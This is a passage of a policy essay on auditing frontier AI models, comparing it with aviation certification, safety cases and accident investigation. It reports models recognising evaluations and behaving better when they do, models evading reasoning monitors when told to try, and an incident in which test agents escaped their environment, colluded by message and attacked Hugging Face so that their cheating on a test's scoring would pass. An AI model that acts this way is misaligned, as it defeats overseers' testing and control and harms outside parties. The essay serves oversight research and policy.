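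A wing bends the same way whether or not engineers are watching, but software can make a product behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they measured emissions on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

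In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's automated test transcripts included statements that it suspected it was being tested. Later that month, Anthropic said it would not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often identified them as tests and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

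The rates in some later tests were much higher. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at the maximum reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

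Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently, and a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that at least one model does. The task offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only one change of wording, chosen because it seemed likely to matter, so peralice calls the result tentative.

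Anthropic has looked for the same effect using tools that read a model's internal state. Its investigators found signs that recognizing a test influenced a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the other results.

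Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published by the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, tested Claude on the same tasks with 280 user identities. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said. The drop was larger for some people, including Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. When she was the user, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell.

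These shifts are small, and recognising a user is different from recognising a test. More worryingly, the newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned the user or a test in their reasoning, though their behaviour still changed. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, as saying, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Auditors could at least avoid using their own names when they test models.

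How often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reported in June that such mentions were significantly more frequent with Claude Sonnet 5 than with earlier models, but Zhong and colleagues found them in only 1.5 percent of trials with Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. A low rate in one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise tests in general.

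However, when OpenAI excluded coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the improvement was not only due to Astra behaving better when it recognised a test, although the comparison could not exclude cases where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

OpenAI also measured how realistic its simulation was by asking another model to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. The model picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have meant it could not tell them apart. Auditors could reasonably ask for a figure like this with every test.

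Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors similarly need to sample an AI model when it does not detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt objected that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. This is a serious drawback for a regulator who has to decide before release, but a limited release to a few customers could first provide some real use to sample.

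### Safety cases

Engineers in some industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step, because no single test can support the whole claim. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led to 167 deaths. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator must accept it before the platform may operate. This approach suits new technology because the regulator does not have to foresee every design.

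*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, and that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first was the easiest to support when models were weaker. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about hacking, because it believes GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

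The next two arguments also have problems. OpenAI's controls include monitors that read the model's reasoning, but Astra could sometimes evade them when told to try. Trust in the model rests largely on tests that Astra may recognise as tests. OpenAI released Astra because it thought the model's better behaviour and the safeguards were enough in combination. That may be right, but a safety case would have required OpenAI to explain how much it relied on each. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and a safety case is a natural place to list them.

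A safety case can also be useless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably destroyed it.

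Even a good argument cannot justify extreme confidence, because the argument itself may be wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, 1,000 times the original estimate.

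Anthropic's risk reports already resemble safety cases, and METR's reviews of them give some idea of how a regulator might examine one. The main difference from the offshore industry is that Anthropic can release a model whether or not METR accepts the argument.

### How close the United States has come

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to show certain new models to the government before release, but it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance, so the government cannot refuse approval. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The final order cut the government's access before release from 90 days to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier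 version of AI executive order* (2026).

The review is also narrower than type certification, focusing mainly on hacking and national security. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models it covers. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought a voluntary process was a step in the right direction. But he told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

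Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Because the models had already been released, forcing their withdrawal was more like grounding an aircraft than refusing to certify one.

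The government also influenced a release before it happened. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), the company limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models, so the request would have been hard to refuse. The title of the Lawfare article seems fair, even though the order disclaims licensing.

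Thirty days is enough time for some useful checks. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with some of its outer safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. But 30 days would not be enough to find very rare failures or to tell whether a model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. An extra 60 days would probably not have been enough either.

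The secrecy of the criteria is a bigger departure from aviation than the short review. Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether the framework would be published. An aircraft manufacturer knows the rules when it applies, and the FAA must issue a certificate if the design meets them. An AI developer in the United States can lose the right to sell a model without ever having a published standard to meet, and passing a secret review gives the public little reason for confidence in a model.

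## When a manufacturer certifies its own product

The FAA delegates most of the checking of a new airliner's design to some of the manufacturer's own employees, who decide for the agency whether parts of the design meet its rules. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's staff had largely certified the MAX for the FAA, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

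### Why the FAA delegates

The engineers who designed a new flight-control computer usually know it best, and they work for the manufacturer. Without them, the FAA would have to hire specialists in every system on every new aircraft and keep them busy between projects. Congress has instead let the agency delegate certification work to them for more than 50 years. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate.

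The manufacturer's staff are supposed to handle familiar, low-risk features while the FAA's engineers concentrate on new or safety-critical ones, but the division can shift during a project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, and Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. A panel of international regulators doubted this was enough and thought some of the engineers knew too little about the MAX to judge whether it complied.

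### From individual engineers to company units

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. Many worked for manufacturers, but the FAA chose them and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009 and authorises whole companies. Experienced companies such as Boeing could then choose and manage their own representatives with little FAA involvement.

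The change saved the FAA a lot of administrative work but put Boeing's managers between the representatives and the agency's experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made. But the older system was not very strict either. The FAA became concerned about one engineer's work in 1997 and took more than three years to drop him.

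In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to reduce the agency's direct involvement in certification still further. They wrote that expecting a profit-making company always to judge itself correctly "contradicts human nature". Their warning was a good one, though they also had an interest in keeping FAA jobs.

### The software that relied on one sensor

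The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines, which made its nose tend to rise when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

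Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. In March 2016, during the MAX's development, Boeing extended the MAX's version to lower speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. FAA guidance does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a higher grade would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the grade depended on how pilots would react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and counter it immediately.

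Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the same false reading would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews on both fatal flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

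Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was wrong. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing kept the finding in its internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to share it.

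### What regulators and pilots did not know

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They worried that calling it new could lead to "greater certification and training impact". A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA approved the plan.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In March 2016, about three hours after its managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. FAA test pilots knew but did not tell the other offices. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times, and it probably did tell some officials. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, where the FAA's other engineers would have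 looked.

The FAA originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017, the FAA rejected the second analysis because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. In December 2015, one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this concern never reached the FAA.

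On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis then found that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if MCAS stayed as it was, according to Good Morning America. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators elsewhere had done so.

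After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had developed MCAS and found no breach of the rules. The House report, written by Democratic staff, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it makes a fair point that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be dangerous. Boeing's representatives had to report whether the design met the rules, but they had no specific duty to report their concerns.

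### How much pressure Boeing's representatives felt

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave Congress the results. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure, most of them more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure. Understanding the process helps little if many of them were afraid to use it. The survey did not measure how often anybody gave in to pressure, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But even if none of the roughly 1,000 representatives who did not answer had felt any pressure, the share of all representatives who had would still be about 13 percent.

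AI developers could run the same survey of the staff who test their models. It would cost almost nothing, and an outside auditor could ask to see the answers.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates any finding on a critical feature, it must check the feature's underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each representative the company selects, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.

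These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but representatives still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation against them harder, but thought it was still possible, for example through pay decisions.

By then Boeing had experienced a different kind of failure. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Factory workers had opened the plug for a repair, but nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work.

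The FAA's own inspectors had signed the final certificate for that aircraft, because in 2019 the agency had taken back the job of issuing certificates for individual MAX jets from Boeing's representatives. The bolts were out of sight behind the cabin wall, and without a record the inspectors had no reason to look for them. Having the government sign the certificate instead of the manufacturer does little good if the records behind it are wrong.

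The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and spent six weeks auditing the factories. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed 7 of 13. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing production problems at Boeing were ineffective.

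In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug failure. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Two weeks later the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month.

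Although the timing looks odd, the FAA reasonably argued that its inspectors would do more good watching aircraft being built than signing papers at the end. Alternating weeks with Boeing also allows a useful test, since the FAA can compare the faults that later turn up in the aircraft each of them cleared.

### Testing the defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation usually argue that flying became very safe while the FAA relied on it. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. In May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes, its acting head said there had been one death in 90 million flights. When the House report came out, the FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

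This record is evidence against the view that delegation is reckless, because there would be far more crashes if manufacturers routinely approved dangerous designs. But the figure of one death covers only US airlines. It leaves out the worst certification failure of the period, the MAX, because both crashes involved foreign airlines. The figure also mostly reflects older designs, whose faults engineers had years to find and fix.

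The record of a new design is a better test. The MAX had two fatal accidents in roughly half a million flights before the FAA grounded it, a rate of about four per million flights. The worldwide average was about 0.5 per million. If the MAX had been as safe as the average airliner, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in that many flights would have been under 3 percent.

That is only weak evidence against delegation, though it is strong evidence against the MAX. FAA engineers might have stopped MCAS if they had known everything about it, as the international panel believed. But they might also have accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which came from the FAA's own guidance. No major country certifies airliners without relying on the manufacturer's engineers, so there is no alternative system to compare delegation with. Delegation seems workable when the regulator reviews the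 novel features itself and has enough experts to understand them. Neither condition was met for MCAS.

### AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had

No US agency has to approve AI models, so developers who judge their own models are not using authority delegated by a regulator. Boeing had less freedom because the FAA wrote the rules, could choose to make any finding itself, and could remove a representative who did the job badly. An employee who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities usually answers only to the developer.

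Giving some of these employees a formal duty to a regulator would therefore be an improvement. The MAX case suggests they would need direct access to the regulator and a duty to report serious concerns, even those no rule covers. They would also need protection for their pay and promotions, which Boeing's representatives still did not fully have in 2024.

The MAX also shows the danger of checking parts separately. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) treats the MAX as a failure of integration, meaning that the parts worked badly together. MCAS responded to the sensor as its designers intended, but the sensor was wrong and the pilots had not learned about the software. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model, its monitoring software and its tools separately, without testing what happens when one of them fails.

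Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57 percent of measures for responsible AI covered the model and only 3 percent covered the full system. They searched for audits of AI systems that went beyond the model and found 58 relevant documents, nearly two-thirds of which proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Their search ended in late 2024, so it doesn't include the deeper assessments of 2026. Even so, an auditor who examines only the model could miss a fault like the one in the MAX.

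### Who does the checking in nine industries

Stein and colleagues looked to nine existing audit systems for guidance on who else should make safety findings if developers should not make most of them alone. Eight of the systems are in the United States and one is in the European Union. They cover aviation, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

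They scored each industry on "criticality", which combines how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They used rough proxies, such as the share of an industry's technical standards still in development. They then scored how involved public bodies were in designing audits, collecting and judging evidence, and checking any private auditors.

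Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. They did the most in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and much less in accounting and radio devices. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments should run the AI tests that involve severe risks, secret information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers.

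The study acknowledges that it does not measure whether any of the nine systems works. It assumes that an audit system is effective if the type of auditor suits the industry. The pattern therefore shows what governments do, which may or may not be wise. The study also counts aviation auditing as heavily public, although Boeing's own staff made most of the findings on the MAX.

On the study's scale from 1 to 3, accounting averages 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. That range is so wide that people can find support in the study whether they already think AI is like nuclear power or only a little riskier than accounting.

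Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a government would need for AI audits. They counted the public staff who work on audits in each US industry, then scaled the counts to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
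| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of AI auditors if the risks stay high, but call the estimate a first approximation. The adjustment is especially unreliable for nuclear cybersecurity, where it raises the estimate from 40 people to more than 1,000. The accounting figure almost certainly excludes the PCAOB, which employs several hundred people to oversee private auditors. Relying on private firms would therefore reduce the number of government staff needed by less than the table suggests.

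### Could governments hire the experts?

Britain has shown that a government can hire some technical AI experts. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The institute pays unusually high salaries for the civil service, and its early access to new models probably helps it recruit.

The United States would find it harder to hire such staff under its normal rules, which cap most civil servants' pay at about $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could avoid the cap by creating a separate body like the PCAOB, which is exempt. If 300 staff cost $500,000 each, including overheads, the total would be $150 million a year, excluding computing power. A levy on the largest developers could easily cover that. Finding suitable people would be harder than finding the money, because a government that hired 300 of them quickly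 would take many from existing evaluators.

For now, private auditors under public oversight seem better for most of the work. They can hire faster, and several already know the developers' systems. The government should keep the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It should not be able to hand those tests to private auditors late in a project because its staff are busy.

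Overseeing private auditors also takes expertise. The FAA's office for Boeing had the legal power to question any finding but often lacked the people or information to do so. Stein and colleagues recommend that government institutes build their skills by auditing advanced models themselves. That is a good reason for the institutes to repeat a sample of the private auditors' tests every year, even if a private firm could do it more cheaply.

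## Investigating accidents and collecting near misses

Boeing and the FAA both believed the 737 MAX was safe when it entered service, but two crashes showed they were wrong. Checks before use will always miss some faults, so aviation also has an agency that investigates accidents and a separate system for collecting near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. AI developers have started to publish accounts of their incidents, and in August 2026 outside researchers reported on one of the most serious.

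### How the NTSB works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. It was originally part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975, reasoning that investigators could not properly judge a department they belonged to. The FAA, which is part of that department, may itself have contributed to an accident through its rules, its approval of the aircraft or its air traffic controllers.

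The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it relies on experts from the organisations involved. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to join the inquiry as "parties", and the FAA takes part by law. The parties' engineers and pilots help examine the wreckage and records, and the parties can propose conclusions. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB's own staff write the analysis.

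A manufacturer may later be sued over an accident it is helping to investigate, which gives it a conflict of interest. RAND warned about this in *Safety in the Skies* (2000), its review for the NTSB. The NTSB's main sanction is to restrict a party's role. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug investigation after Boeing discussed the case with reporters without permission.

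At the end of an investigation, the board's members vote on the "probable cause", their explanation of why the accident happened. It can include decisions that people made years earlier. Federal law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute its wording. But plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports in court, and those may be enough to win.

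The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and explain any refusal. The FAA, which is part of the department, for decades refused recommendations for better flight recorders. The FAA and the NTSB often disagree because only the FAA has to weigh the cost of a new rule. Not having to weigh cost probably makes the NTSB's advice more candid, but some of its recommendations may cost more than they are worth.

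### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controller had understood an instruction differently. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

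The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary because the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a history of the scheme that replaced it, explains that the FAA recognised this problem and asked NASA to run the system instead. NASA knew a great deal about aviation and had no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

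Linda Connell, who later directed the system, told AOPA, an association of private pilots, that there was a "significant bureaucratic battle" over immunity. James Dow, the FAA's acting head in 1975, insisted on immunity strong enough to get people to talk. Legislation later named NASA as the recipient of the reports, so that the FAA could not give the job to another third party.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to say. A pilot who breaks a rule and files within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with another recent violation.

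In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to narrow the immunity, arguing that it interfered with enforcement. Pilots and members of Congress objected, and Bond compromised. The FAA can now record a pilot's violation but waives the penalty. That seems a reasonable balance, since the agency keeps a record of repeat offenders and pilots still have a reason to report.

People had filed more than 1.3 million reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System by July 2016, an average of more than 30,000 a year (Connell, 2016, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA analysts remove names and other identifying details and study the reports for hazards. They warn the FAA and others about urgent problems, publish a newsletter and add reports to a public database.

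The database is much better at revealing a hazard than at measuring how common it is. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that its pilots have become more willing to report problems. The number of accidents the system has prevented is also hard to estimate, because prevented accidents can't be counted.

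### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Less than six weeks later, the NTSB published figures on earlier close calls there. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time, helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these events, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

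NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Congress had voted in 2024 to add 10 daily flights at the airport, apparently without knowing about the close calls (Marshall Independent's *Close calls at Washington D.C. airport raise questions* (2025)).

The investigation shows how much a good recorder can reveal. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the controller had warned the helicopter crew about an airliner "circling" to a different runway, but the helicopter's voice recorder showed that the crew did not receive the word "circling." About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button, which blocked part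 of the instruction. The crew twice said they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it.

The NTSB began its statement of probable cause for the midair collision over the Potomac River with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that local controllers had raised concerns. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting. An inquiry meant to assign blame might have stopped at the crew or the controller, who was handling 12 aircraft while doing two jobs.

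The 85 closest encounters should have worried anybody who looked at them, though hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Thousands of close encounters had ended safely, and an FAA official could have taken them as evidence that pilots were good at avoiding one another. Homendy's testimony describes a similar effect on the controller, who had seen the procedure work so often that a failure was harder to notice. Reports are of little use unless somebody has the job of analysing them and the authority to act.

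The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, and Congress then argued over how many to write into law. The NTSB refused to support an early House bill, partly because it wanted more aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. A Senate bill that NTSB chair Homendy preferred fell one vote short in the House in February 2026 (The Independent, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). The following month, the NTSB said that a revised House bill would address its recommendations. Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026) reports that in late July Homendy was still urging Congress to end the standoff.

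### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reconstructs the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

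Hugging Face had called the FBI by then. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents had also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August.

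*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

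The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that their cheating would pass. Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already found a way to produce them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed this motive.

### What the investigators could not examine

The NTSB's powers come from law, while the investigators at OpenAI worked on terms the company had agreed to.

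| | NTSB after an airline accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The NTSB, as the law requires | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Scope | Anything that may have contributed | Seven agreed questions about a period OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | Recorders, wreckage and records, with subpoenas if necessary | Data that OpenAI supplied, often on request |
| Time | Usually a year or more | Six days on site |
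| Control of publication | The NTSB | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Remedies | Public recommendations | Outside the scope |

The agreed questions covered which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. They excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's fixes would work, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Under similar limits, the NTSB could describe what a crew did on the day of a crash but could not examine the crew's training or recommend changes.

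METR had asked for more in a proposal it published the day before the terms were agreed. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, search the training data, and retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts had caused the problem. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

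On the forum LessWrong, where the report was titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One said the result could not be called independent, and wanted companies to give a neutral party "NTSB-level access" or Congress to require it. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when its first sets of data proved inadequate.

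Both have a point. OpenAI was open by industry standards, and the investigators reported that, except where they noted it, the company had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not have to consider this risk, because Boeing cannot decline an investigation.

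### Months of delay, and rules that might not apply

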